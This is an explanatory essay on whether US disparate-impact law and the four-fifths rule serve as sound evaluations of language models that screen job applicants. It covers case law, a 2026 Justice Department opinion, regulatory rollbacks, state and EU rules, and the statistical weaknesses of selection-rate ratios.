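# Do legal tests of employment discrimination work as evaluations of language model decisions?

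## The legal tests and how language models screen applicants

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since then, courts, agencies and social scientists have developed a few tools for checking whether employers obey it. Investigators compare the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups. Courts ask the employer to show that a hiring practice is related to the job. Researchers send employers applications that differ only in the applicant's name, to see which applicants they call back. These tools date from a time when managers made hiring decisions, perhaps with the help of a written test.

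Employers now also use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to help screen applicants. Researchers and regulators have applied the legal tests for discrimination to these models with little change. A test that works well enough in court may still be a poor way to find out whether a model's decisions about applicants are fair or good.

### How a language model screens

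A language model takes in text and produces text. To screen applicants with one, an employer or its software vendor assembles a prompt from the job posting, the text of an application and an instruction, such as to say whether the applicant should be interviewed. The model returns a yes or no, a score, or a ranking.

The choice of output format affects who is selected. Suppose an employer has 400 applicants and time to interview 40. With a yes-or-no prompt, the number of yeses depends on the model and the wording of the instruction, and could as easily be 20 as 200. With scores from 0 to 100, the recruiter picks the cut-off and may find 60 applicants tied at 85. To produce a ranking, the software must either put several applications in one prompt or combine many two-way comparisons, so a candidate's place can depend on who else was in the batch. The law's statistics count people selected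 and people turned away, so they describe the combined effect of the model, the instruction, the cut-off and whatever the recruiter does next. The same scores can yield a large gap between groups at one cut-off and hardly any at another.

An earlier kind of hiring software learned from the employer's own files. Engineers took the résumés of past applicants, along with records of whom the company had hired or how those people had performed, and fitted a formula to distinguish the successes from the rest. Such a formula could reproduce past bias. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned one of these tools after finding that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". A language model usually isn't trained on the employer's records. Its developer trains it on a large body of general text and then tunes it to follow instructions, and the employer supplies only the prompt.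 The model therefore doesn't learn directly from the prejudices of that employer's past managers, though it does learn associations from the general text. But usually nobody has checked its scores against how people went on to perform in the job, so an 85 for a warehouse supervisor or a paediatric nurse has no established connection to job performance.

Language models are very easy to experiment on. A researcher can submit the same résumé to a model a thousand times at little cost, changing only the name, whereas a human recruiter would soon notice the repetition.

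### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognises two kinds of employment discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. Disparate impact means harm to a protected group from a neutral practice that the employer cannot justify, and the plaintiff does not have to prove intent. An employer who writes "prefer men" into a language model's prompt commits disparate treatment. If the employer instead tells the model to favour unbroken work histories, the practice is neutral, but it may screen out more women than men because more women take time off to raise children. A dispute over that outcome would be about disparate impact.

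Language models also produce a case that doesn't fit neatly into either disparate treatment or disparate impact. A model given a neutral prompt may still score the same résumé lower under a name common among Black Americans. This resembles disparate treatment because the trait, or a signal of it, changed the result, but disparate-treatment claims depend on the employer's motive, and no one at the company wanted the result or knew of it. The evidence of motive looks much stronger if the employer has seen the result and keeps using the model, though even then knowledge is not the same as purpose. A plaintiff would probably plead both theories.

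### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

Disparate impact entered the law in 1971 with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on standardised tests for its better jobs at a North Carolina plant where it had until then kept Black workers in the lowest-paid department. It added a written test on the day Title VII took effect. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without intent, because neither was significantly related to doing the jobs well and both kept out Black applicants at much higher rates. The Court cited 1960 census figures showing that 34 per cent of white men in the state had finished high school, against 12 per cent of Black men.

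Four years later, in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*, the Court closely examined an employer's proof and found it inadequate. Shortly before trial, the paper company had hired a psychologist to find out whether workers' test scores correlated with their supervisors' rankings. They did for some groups of jobs but not for others. Nobody could tell what the supervisors had been judging, and the study covered only experienced white workers, although the company gave the tests to new applicants, many of them young and not white. A vendor today offers much the same kind of evidence when it reports that a model's scores agree with recruiters' ratings across a mix of jobs and on whatever résumés were available.

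Four federal bodies jointly adopted the Uniform Guidelines in 1978: the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, the Departments of Labor and Justice, and the Civil Service Commission, which then ran federal hiring. Under the Guidelines, a selection procedure with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it by producing evidence of a specified kind that it measures or predicts what the job requires. The four-fifths rule also comes from the Guidelines. Under this rule of thumb, a group's selection rate is evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate.

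In 1989 the Supreme Court made disparate impact cases harder for plaintiffs to win. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, it ruled that the plaintiff must identify the specific practice that caused a disparity. It also ruled that the employer need only produce some evidence of a business reason for the practice, and that the plaintiff must then persuade the court that the reason did not justify it. Congress reversed the second ruling in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and wrote the disparate impact test into Title VII.

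To begin a case, the plaintiff must now show statistically that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. If the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the plaintiff may treat the process as one practice. This could matter when a résumé parser, a model and a recruiter all contribute to the result.

The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Congress defined "demonstrate" to include persuading the court, so the employer loses on this point if its evidence is only as strong as the plaintiff's.

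An employer who justifies its screening method can still lose the case by refusing to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. Plaintiffs found it hard to show that a written test had such an alternative, because somebody had to devise another test and try it out. With a language model, the alternative may be a reworded prompt or a different model, and an analyst can run it on the same applications in an afternoon. The analyst would then know whether the gap between groups shrinks, but would need evidence of how people perform on the job to know whether the alternative picks equally good workers.

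The 1991 Act also bars employers from adjusting scores, or using different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer who finds a gap in a model's scores can change the model or the criteria, but cannot use the simplest fix, which is to add points to the score of every member of the lower-scoring group.

### Legal tests used as evaluations

In court, if the gap in selection rates is large enough, the employer must defend the practice; otherwise, the claim fails. An evaluator, meaning anyone who wants to know whether a model is fit for the work, uses the same number as a grade, so it has to be much more reliable. A court can use a crude first filter because an employer with good reasons can give them at the next step. When a vendor prints the ratio of selection rates on a fact sheet as proof of fairness, there is no later step at which anyone considers the reasons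 for a gap.

To serve as an evaluation, a legal test has to give the same result when two competent people apply it to the same model, and they should agree on what it measures. Selection rates make this difficult because they depend on who applied and where the recruiter set the cut-off, as well as on the model. The test also has to predict what the model will do in use, with real applications, the vendor's actual prompt, and a recruiter who may or may not follow the model's advice. An experiment that swaps names on tidy, invented résumés could be flawless and still fail to predict this.

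An evaluation also has to separate good models from bad ones. A program that picks applicants by lottery will, given enough applicants, select every group at about the same rate and pass any comparison of rates, although it is useless to the employer and unfair to the best candidates in every group. Title VII offers no remedy against the lottery. The step most concerned with the quality of the selection is business necessity, where an employer has to show that its practice serves the job, but that step comes up only after a comparison of rates has revealed a disparity.

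### The Justice Department opinion of June 2026

The federal government has largely stopped using disparate impact. In 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to stop enforcing it. The EEOC dropped its disparate impact claims, and on 4 June 2026 it adopted a national enforcement plan that prioritizes cases of intentional discrimination, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026).

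The legal case for the retreat came five days later, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, had requested the opinion from the office, which is part of the Justice Department and advises the executive branch on the law. The office begins by arguing that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another. If a disparity by itself exposes employers to liability, their safest course is to monitor the racial make-up of their hires and adjust it. The office argues that this means deciding by race, which the Constitution does not let the government compel or encourage.

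The Office of Legal Counsel's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven's fire department held a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others, then threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII's ban on disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost such a suit. The office takes the case to show that the threat of liability pushes employers into race-based decisions even when they would not be liable.

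The office does not conclude that disparate impact must go altogether. It relies on the principle that one should read a statute, where possible, so as to avoid constitutional trouble, and it reads disparate impact as a device for detecting hidden intent. It finds a model in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), where the Supreme Court confined liability under a section of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. On this reading three things change:

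- An employer meets the business-necessity defence by showing that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Selection procedures such as aptitude tests and background checks are presumptively job-related.
- The plaintiff must show, from the first pleading onwards, that the specific practice caused the disparity.
- The plaintiff must prove that an alternative would be equally effective for the employer, cost and other burdens included, as well as less unequal in its results.

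The Office of Legal Counsel also argues that the Uniform Guidelines' validation rules impose a burden that Title VII does not. It counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for one kind of validation study, 25 for another and 19 for a third. Under the opinion, plaintiffs may still use statistics as evidence of a pattern of intentional discrimination. When the Justice Department announced the opinion, it told businesses that using tools such as SAT scores and criminal-background checks would not violate Title VII simply because groups fare differently on them.

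The relaxed defence would excuse almost any use of a language model to screen applicants. A model that scores a résumé against the job posting has some plausible connection with the job, even if its scores are inaccurate. Under the Guidelines, an employer whose model had an adverse impact would need a study to defend it. On the office's reading, the plaintiff would have to show that using the model was irrational or arbitrary, so courts could hardly use the business-necessity step to distinguish a good screening model from a mediocre one.

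A group of former EEOC officials, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, replied on 1 July. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, summarises their case. They argue that Title VII was never only about motive, because since 1964 it has also covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They say the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that Justice Scalia wrote for himself alone, and does not address how the majority reconciled the two kinds of claim. They add that *Callais* concerned deliberately drawing electoral districts by race, and that the office identified no evidence that the established reading pressures employers into racial decisions. They also call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine automated systems, and warn that the opinion seems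 designed to let employers use AI screening tools that no one has validated.

The former officials have the stronger argument on the burden of proof. Congress put the burden of persuasion on the employer in 1991, as the Office of Legal Counsel itself recounts, and a presumption that practices are job-related shifts much of that burden back to the plaintiff. The requirement that an alternative be "equally effective" also has weak legal support. The office adds those words in square brackets when it quotes the statute. Congress tied the concept of an alternative practice to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*, and the office's earlier authority for the phrase is an opinion that only a plurality of justices joined. The constitutional concern is harder to dismiss. The majority in *Ricci* expressly declined to decide whether a legitimate fear of disparate-impact liability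 could ever justify discriminatory treatment under the Constitution, and it is uncertain how the current Court would rule.

### What remains of the Guidelines, the records and the right to sue

The opinion did not repeal the Uniform Guidelines. Each agency that adopted them has to remove them from its own rules, and by December 2026 the agencies had completed part of that process.

The Office of Personnel Management, successor to the Civil Service Commission, was the first to remove the Guidelines, striking them from the federal hiring regulations in an interim rule. The rule took effect on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. OPM kept the older requirements that selection practices be job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis. A federal agency that screens with a language model must therefore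 still connect the screening to the job, but it no longer has the Guidelines' instructions for doing so. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*, effective 26 October, withdrew rules for federal contractors and, as HR Daily Advisor noted, the department's version of the Guidelines with them.

The EEOC's version is the one that matters for most private employers. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the commission's general reasons for its current round of rule changes are that the texts are outdated, conflict with later law or are needlessly burdensome. A National Law Review survey of the federal regulatory agenda found the Guidelines split between two tracks. The EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive portions, which include the validation framework, through a final rule projected for November 2026 and effective in January 2027, but had not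 yet issued it. Most recently, the proposed rescission went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Oddly, the White House office that reviews regulations had extended the government's authority to collect information under the same Guidelines as recently as June, as DirectEmployers (2026) pointed out to federal contractors.

The EEOC has also moved to stop collecting demographic records from employers. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees and federal contractors with at least 50 have had to file the EEO-1, a yearly form that breaks down their workforce by sex, race and ethnicity in ten broad job categories. On 21 July the commission voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement. Greene (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that the commission argued that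 enforcement does not need the data, the burden outweighs the benefit, and the collection may itself promote discrimination. The EEOC (2026) took comments until 24 August. Hsu (2026) reported in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* that the commission voted 2–1 on 8 December to end the collection.

This loss has a limited effect on audits of screening software. The EEO-1 counts people already on the payroll, so it could never have been used to calculate a model's selection rates. Calculating those rates requires records of who applied, which the Guidelines call on employers to keep by race and sex.

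As Husch Blackwell stresses, an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel does not amend Title VII or bind a federal court, so a rejected applicant can still bring a disparate-impact suit under the 1991 text. The opinion also does not cover age discrimination, because age claims fall under a different statute and raise different constitutional questions. That matters for the closely watched suit against the hiring-software company Workday, which is largely about age. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes employers' difficulty in deciding whether to keep testing their tools for disparate impact. Testing means looking at results by race, which the Justice Department now regards with suspicion, but an employer who stops may face a private suit with no test results to show the court.

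Many states have their own disparate-impact laws, and some have strengthened them in response to the federal retreat, as the National Law Review notes. California's rules on automated hiring systems, in force since October 2025, make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination claim. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against a protected group. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact regulations in December 2025. New York City instead requires employers who use certain automated tools to publish an audit of selection or scoring rates.

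European law has a similar doctrine, called indirect discrimination. Under the EU's equality directives and Britain's Equality Act 2010, a neutral provision, criterion or practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can justify it. The employer must have a legitimate aim and use means that are appropriate and necessary or, in the British wording, proportionate. This is much stricter than "rational, convenient, or helpful". Neither system has a four-fifths rule; courts judge the disadvantage case by case. The EU also regulates the software directly. Its AI Act of 2024 classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, examine data for bias and allow for human oversight, and employers must assign competent people to that oversight. The Act as passed applied these duties from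 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Britain has no equivalent law, so an applicant whom a model rejects there has to rely on the Equality Act and data-protection law.

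## What the ratio of selection rates measures and misses

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the employer selects. The adverse impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a language model advances 90 per cent of white applicants and 67 per cent of Black applicants, the ratio is 67/90, or 0.74. This is below 0.80, so the four-fifths rule treats the result as evidence of adverse impact.

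When there are more than two groups, the analyst compares each group's selection rate with the highest rate. In the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, a 1979 commentary on the Uniform Guidelines, an employer hires 60 per cent of white applicants, 51 per cent of Black applicants, 48 per cent of Hispanic applicants and 45 per cent of American Indian applicants. The ratios to the white rate are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. Only a ratio below 0.80 counts as evidence of adverse impact, so the American Indian rate qualifies and the Hispanic rate, at exactly 0.80, does not.

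The calculation uses only two counts per group, so it takes no account of how qualified the applicants were. It shows that a disparity exists but not what caused it, as *PopResume* (2026), a study of bias in AI résumé screeners, points out. A model that marks down applicants without a nursing licence could produce the same ratio of 0.74 as one that marks down applicants with certain surnames.

### A rule of thumb mistaken for the law

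The agencies that wrote the four-fifths rule meant it to help their staff decide which gaps deserved attention, not to define discrimination. The staff needed such a rule because employers had to validate a selection procedure only if it had an adverse impact. Under the regulation as codified, EEOC (2024), a smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruiting drive has made the pool of applicants unusual.

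Courts give the rule even less weight. The lead opinion in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) said that the rule "has not provided more than a rule of thumb for the courts". In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), Black police officers challenged a drug test on hair samples. Over eight years, about 1.3 per cent of Black officers' tests were positive for cocaine, against 0.3 per cent of white officers'. Almost everybody passed, so the ratio of passing rates was about 0.99. The appeals court still held that the officers had shown a disparate impact, because chance could not plausibly explain the gap across thousands of tests.

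Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, conclude from these cases that courts may find a disparate impact when the ratio is above four-fifths and may decline to find one when it is below. The EEOC took a similar view of hiring software in *Select Issues*, 2023 guidance that it has since removed from its website. The guidance suggested that employers ask a vendor whether it had checked its tool with the four-fifths rule or with a test of statistical significance, which courts often prefer.

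Computer scientists nevertheless treated the 0.80 threshold as though it were the law. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) called this "epistemic trespassing", meaning that experts in one field were passing judgement in another. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) still describes the rule as the "dominant legal test" for adverse impact in the United States. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) more carefully calls it a heuristic, but adds that in practice people consider a language model fair if most of its ratios fall between 0.8 and 1. People are therefore using the rule as a pass mark for models, although it was not written for that purpose.

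### Chance and the number of applicants

Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each select 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.67. The first firm picked 30 of 100 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants. The second picked three of ten men and two of ten women. If the second firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the four-fifths rule would have indicated adverse impact against men.

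A significance test asks how easily chance could produce a gap this large if the process treated both groups alike. The usual one for selection rates is the two-proportion z-test. Write $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the two selection rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the numbers of applicants, and $\hat p$ for the selection rate of both groups together. Then

$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

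The denominator is the typical size of a gap that arises by luck. By convention, a z of 1.96 or more is significant, because luck alone produces a gap that large in either direction about 5 per cent of the time. If the selection rates are 30 and 20 per cent, the ratio is 0.67 however many people apply, but z is about 0.5 with ten applicants per group, 1.6 with 100 and 5.2 with 1,000.

Fisher's exact test, which courts also use, suits small numbers because it counts the possible outcomes directly. The smaller firm made five offers to a pool of ten men and ten women. If it had chosen at random, women would have received two or fewer offers exactly half the time, so its result is no evidence of discrimination.

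The four-fifths rule does not account for chance. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, an early statistical study, found that the rule is often wrong in both directions. If a process gives every applicant the same 25 per cent chance of selection, and each of two groups has 100 applicants, one group's rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's more than a third of the time. If the true selection rates are 50 per cent for one group and 35 per cent for the other, a ratio of 0.70, and each group has 50 applicants, the observed ratio will still exceed 0.80 more than a quarter of the time.

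Requiring statistical significance prevents the false alarms but makes real disparities easier to miss. If an employer selects ten of 20 men and five of 20 women, the ratio is 0.50, but z is only about 1.6, too low to be significant. The agencies said they chose a rule of thumb because, when an employer selects few people, a significance test will often fail to confirm even a large real difference.

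Experiments on language models usually have the opposite problem, because their samples can be large enough to make trivial differences statistically significant. For given selection rates, z grows with the square root of the number of applications, and a researcher can generate applications almost for free. With 20,000 synthetic résumés per group, selection rates of 50 and 49 per cent give a z of 2.0, which is significant, and a ratio of 0.98, which hardly anyone would care about. A model is unlikely to treat two groups exactly alike, so a large enough test set will find a significant difference in almost any model.

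The precision of such results can also mislead. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* reanalysed an earlier experiment on résumé screening and estimated that between 54.11 and 56.70 per cent of screening scenarios caused harm. That interval is very narrow, but according to the paper, the remaining uncertainty comes from not knowing how screening works in the real world, which more synthetic résumés cannot reduce. The formula for z also assumes that applicants are independent of one another, so fifty résumés sent through a model a thousand times each cannot be counted as 50,000 applicants. For the same reason, experiments that send in the same résumé under two names need a test designed for matched pairs.

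Reporting a confidence interval makes the ratio more informative. For selection rates of 30 and 20 per cent, with 100 applicants per group, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.41 to 1.09, which is consistent with both a severe disparity and none. With 1,000 per group, it runs from 0.57 to 0.78, which shows that the gap is real and large.

### Selectivity

The ratio also depends on how many people the employer wants to select. Suppose a model's scores follow bell curves with the same spread in two groups, but one group's average is 0.2 standard deviations higher. The difference is modest, so a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other only about 56 per cent of the time. The employer selects everyone above some cut-off.

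| Higher group passing | Lower group passing | Ratio of selection rates | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86.0% | 0.96 | 4.0 | 1.40 |
| 50% | 42.1% | 0.84 | 7.9 | 1.16 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 | 3.1 | 1.03 |
| 1% | 0.58% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

The model and the applicants are the same in every row. An employer passes the four-fifths rule if it interviews half the higher group, but fails badly if it interviews only a tenth. This is because the two curves are almost equally high near the middle, but as the cut-off moves further into the upper tail, the higher group increasingly outnumbers the lower one among the applicants above it.

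Statistical significance, however, is harder to reach when a smaller share of applicants passes. With these scores, an analyst would need about 300 applicants per group to reach a z of 1.96 when half the higher-scoring group passes, about 630 when a tenth passes and about 3,300 when one in a hundred does. A very selective employer will therefore tend to fail the four-fifths rule but have too few applicants for anyone to show that the gap is not due to chance.

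Raghavan and Kim doubt that the four-fifths rule catches the most serious disparities. In their example, one employer hires 2 per cent of white applicants and 1.5 per cent of Black applicants, and fails with a ratio of 0.75. Another hires 90 and 73 per cent, and passes with 0.81. If each hired Black applicants at the same rate as white applicants, the first would hire one more of every 200 Black applicants, and the second would hire 17 more of every 100.

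The last column of the table gives the ratio of rejection rates instead. When 90 per cent of the higher group is selected, members of the lower group are 40 per cent more likely to be rejected, yet the ratio of selection rates is still high, at 0.96. In a starker hypothetical example from the 1979 commentary, an employer refuses anyone with an arrest record, which excludes 10 per cent of Hispanic applicants and 4 per cent of non-Hispanic white applicants. The ratio of selection rates is 0.94, but Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be excluded, and the agencies said they would treat this as adverse impact. The same problem arises when an employer uses a language model only to reject the weakest tenth of applications. The ratio of selection rates will look good almost whatever the model does, so an auditor should look at who is in the rejected tenth.

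### Cut-offs on a short scale

Employers often ask a language model for a score from 1 to 5, so there are only a few possible cut-offs. Suppose the model gives 10 per cent of men a 5, 30 per cent a 4 and 35 per cent a 3, and that for women the figures are 7, 30 and 40 per cent. If the employer interviews only applicants who score 5, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.70. With a cut-off of 4, it is 37/40, or 0.93. With a cut-off of 3, the employer interviews 77 per cent of women and 75 per cent of men, so women do slightly better.

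A vendor who wanted a good number could report the ratio at a cutoff of 3. But if a recruiter then works down the list from the 5s and stops when the interview slots are full, the women's disadvantage returns, and the published ratio doesn't reflect it. Raghavan and Kim warn that a screening tool can pass at its own stage while its rankings still influence later ones. The scores are also too coarse for an employer who wants to select a fifth of the applicants, because there are too few 5s, and adding all the 4s gives too many. The employer has to choose among the 4s by some other criterion, perhaps the order in which applications arrived, and the selection rate then reflects that criterion as well as the model's scores.

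Some uses of a language model produce no selection rate. If the model writes a paragraph about each candidate for a recruiter to read, it neither selects nor rejects anyone. The wording could be biased, and Raghavan and Kim consider tests of selection rates poorly suited to detecting that bias.

### Adding jobs and stages together

A vendor whose model screens for many employers may add up all the decisions and publish one ratio. The total can be badly misleading. Here is a model that screens for two jobs:

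| Job | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 16 of 20 (80%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Analyst | 16 of 80 (20%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Both together | 32 of 100 (32%) | 51 of 100 (51%) |

In each job the ratio for Black applicants is 0.75, but in the combined figures they appear to have a large advantage because most of them applied for the warehouse job, where the model selects most applicants. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Combining the figures can also make a model appear to favour one group when it treats both equally. If the model picked 80 per cent of both groups for the warehouse job and 20 per cent of both for the analyst job, and most Black applicants applied to be analysts while most other applicants applied to the warehouse, the combined ratio could fall far below 0.80 without a disparity in either job.

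Something like this happened on a large scale at pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company's models were classifiers trained on how people played the games, not language models, but the arithmetic of pooling is the same. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The lowest ratio, between the rates for Black and white applicants, is 0.90.

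Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.80 and z was at least 1.96. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 17.6 per cent showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Because some of several hundred significance tests will come out positive by chance, they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which holds the expected share of false positives among the flagged positions to 5 per cent. After the correction, 10.6 per cent of positions were still flagged, and these had received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates. When the positions were grouped into broad occupations, adverse impact showed up only in architecture and engineering.

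These figures probably understate the problem. Some 62 per cent of applicants had not reported belonging to any of the four racial groups in the study, and the analysis excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants who reported their race. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to measure adverse impact position by position, as the Guidelines already did for a single employer. This makes the samples smaller. A language model that screens applicants for a thousand small firms may make many decisions in total but too few for any one job to show adverse impact.

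Combining the results of all the stages of a hiring process can also hide a disparity. Under the Guidelines, agencies looked first at the final result for each job, and if that showed no adverse impact, they usually did not examine the separate steps. A model could therefore screen out many women, and nobody would examine it if the recruiter then favoured women among those who were left. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state had promoted Black candidates at a good overall rate after an exam that had excluded many of them. The Supreme Court rejected the overall rate as a defence and held that the people the exam had excluded still had a claim.

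### Small groups and missing applicants

Under the 1979 commentary, employers should compare men with women, and racial groups with one another, but not, say, Black women with white men. The agencies reasoned that a neutral procedure with no impact on either sex or any race was unlikely to have one on a combination of the two. But it can. Suppose a model selects 60 per cent each of white men and Black women, and 40 per cent each of white women and Black men, with equal numbers of applicants in each group. The rate is 50 per cent for men, women, white applicants and Black applicants, so the ratios for sex and race are both 1.00, while the ratio of the lowest subgroup rate to the highest is 0.67. The later *Select Issues* took a broader view and applied Title VII to combinations such as Asian women.

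Splitting applicants into more and smaller groups makes chance differences between them larger. The adverse impact ratio adds to the problem because it compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate, which chance tends to inflate. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) encountered a version of this problem in *AgentFairBench*, which tested language models on profiles that differed only in the name. In an early draft, they found that scores varied across six groups about 2.4 times as much as between two runs on the same profile, and they took this for a substantial disparity. They then proved that the spread across six groups will be about 2.25 times the difference between two runs even when the model treats everyone alike.

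In the same study, one of 34 combinations of model and test conditions fell below the four-fifths line, with selection rates of 50.0 and 64.6 per cent. The test used 24 synthetic profiles, and Morla and colleagues caution that the rule ignores sampling error and that samples of that size easily trigger it. One low ratio among 34 could also arise by chance, so it deserves little weight. The Guidelines did not require yearly calculations for groups that made up less than 2 per cent of the labour force or the applicable workforce. This avoids meaningless ratios, but it leaves a model's treatment of those people unchecked.

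Every selection rate also depends on who counts as an applicant. The commentary counts anyone who has expressed interest in the job, except those who withdraw. This definition can penalise an employer for recruiting more widely. Suppose a firm selects 30 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. It then advertises to women with less experience, another 100 apply, and it selects ten of them. Its ratio falls from 1.00 to 0.67, even though it has selected ten more women.

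The definition of a selection rate fails when software searches for candidates, because nobody has applied. Raghavan and Kim describe a tool that searches a platform's profiles and recommends the ten best matches to a recruiter. The pool might be everyone on the platform, everyone in the industry or everyone with the right qualifications, and the ratio will differ with each choice. A similar question comes up with ordinary applications if a form rejects everyone without a driving licence before the model reads anything. An audit that counts only the applicants who passed the form will miss the form's effect on selection rates.

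### The ratio as a target

Courts review decisions that an employer has already made about real people, whereas developers use the ratio before any such decisions exist, as a constraint on the model. Researchers have an algorithm find the most accurate model whose ratio is at least 0.80. Commercial developers more often build a model, test its selection rates, remove the inputs that contribute most to any gap, and rebuild it until it passes. An employer using a language model can similarly reword the prompt until the ratio on a test file reaches 0.80.

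A model passes or fails the four-fifths rule only on particular data. Raghavan and Kim note that a model with equal selection rates in New York may not have them in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. They also note that a test file can match the real applicants in race and sex but differ from them in education or work history. A vendor can therefore truthfully say only that its model passed on a particular file at a particular cut-off, not that it passes in general.

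The vendor also chooses the file of test résumés. Imagine a model that selects 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women in a test, for a ratio of 0.67. If the vendor adds 50 women with excellent résumés and the model selects them all, it has selected 90 of 150 women and the ratio rises to 1.00, but real applicants will fare the same as before. A vendor worried about significance tests can instead use a smaller file, which makes a difference in selection rates less likely to be statistically significant. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey of fairness measures, describes equal selection rates as particularly easy to game.

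A model can also select from two groups at equal rates but choose less accurately from one of them. Suppose it picks 20 people from each of two groups of 100. It chooses well from the first group, and 16 of the 20 turn out to be good at the job, but it chooses almost at random from the second, and only eight do. The ratio is 1.00, even though good candidates in the second group have lost jobs to weaker ones. The employer may then conclude that people from that group make poor workers.

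A more familiar complaint is that the target reduces accuracy. If the groups in a pool differ in their share of qualified people, a developer who insists on equal rates must sometimes pass over a stronger candidate for a weaker one. This is true, but it isn't the main objection, because Raghavan and Kim cite evidence that developers can often find several models with similar accuracy and quite different disparities. Gaming and unrepresentative data are harder problems, because a better search for models doesn't address them.

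The ratio is a sensible target in some settings. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) trained a résumé scorer on gender-biased scores and used the ratio to judge how well it had removed the bias. The underlying "blind" scores in that dataset had the same distribution for men and women, so a fair scorer should have selected both at the same rate. An employer with real applications can't be sure that fair scores would be distributed equally.

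### The case for the ratio, and some better measures

Even so, Raghavan and Kim do not want to abolish comparisons of selection rates. Anyone with the counts can calculate a ratio, including a rejected applicant's lawyer who has no access to the model. The ratio describes actual outcomes, whatever the vendor says about its methods, and it does not depend on the employer's opinion of who was a good hire. If a company's managers spent years underrating women, a model that predicts their ratings will score well on accuracy, and a comparison of selection rates may be the only check that shows something is wrong. Firms that expect such a comparison also have a reason to look for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap.

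These are good reasons to calculate the ratio, but not to treat it as a pass mark. Raghavan and Kim propose that an audit before deployment should add three measures:

- *Predictive validity* is how well the model's scores predict the outcome the employer cares about, such as whether a person stays two years. For a yes-or-no model, the auditor would report precision, the share of recommended people who turn out well, and recall, the share of people who would turn out well that the model recommends.
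- *Differential validity* is the difference in that accuracy between groups. It would expose the model that chooses carefully from one group and almost at random from another.
- *Subgroup calibration* is whether the same score means the same thing for everyone. If men who score 80 go on to perform better than women who score 80, the scores are flattering the women, and if they perform worse, the scores are holding the women back.

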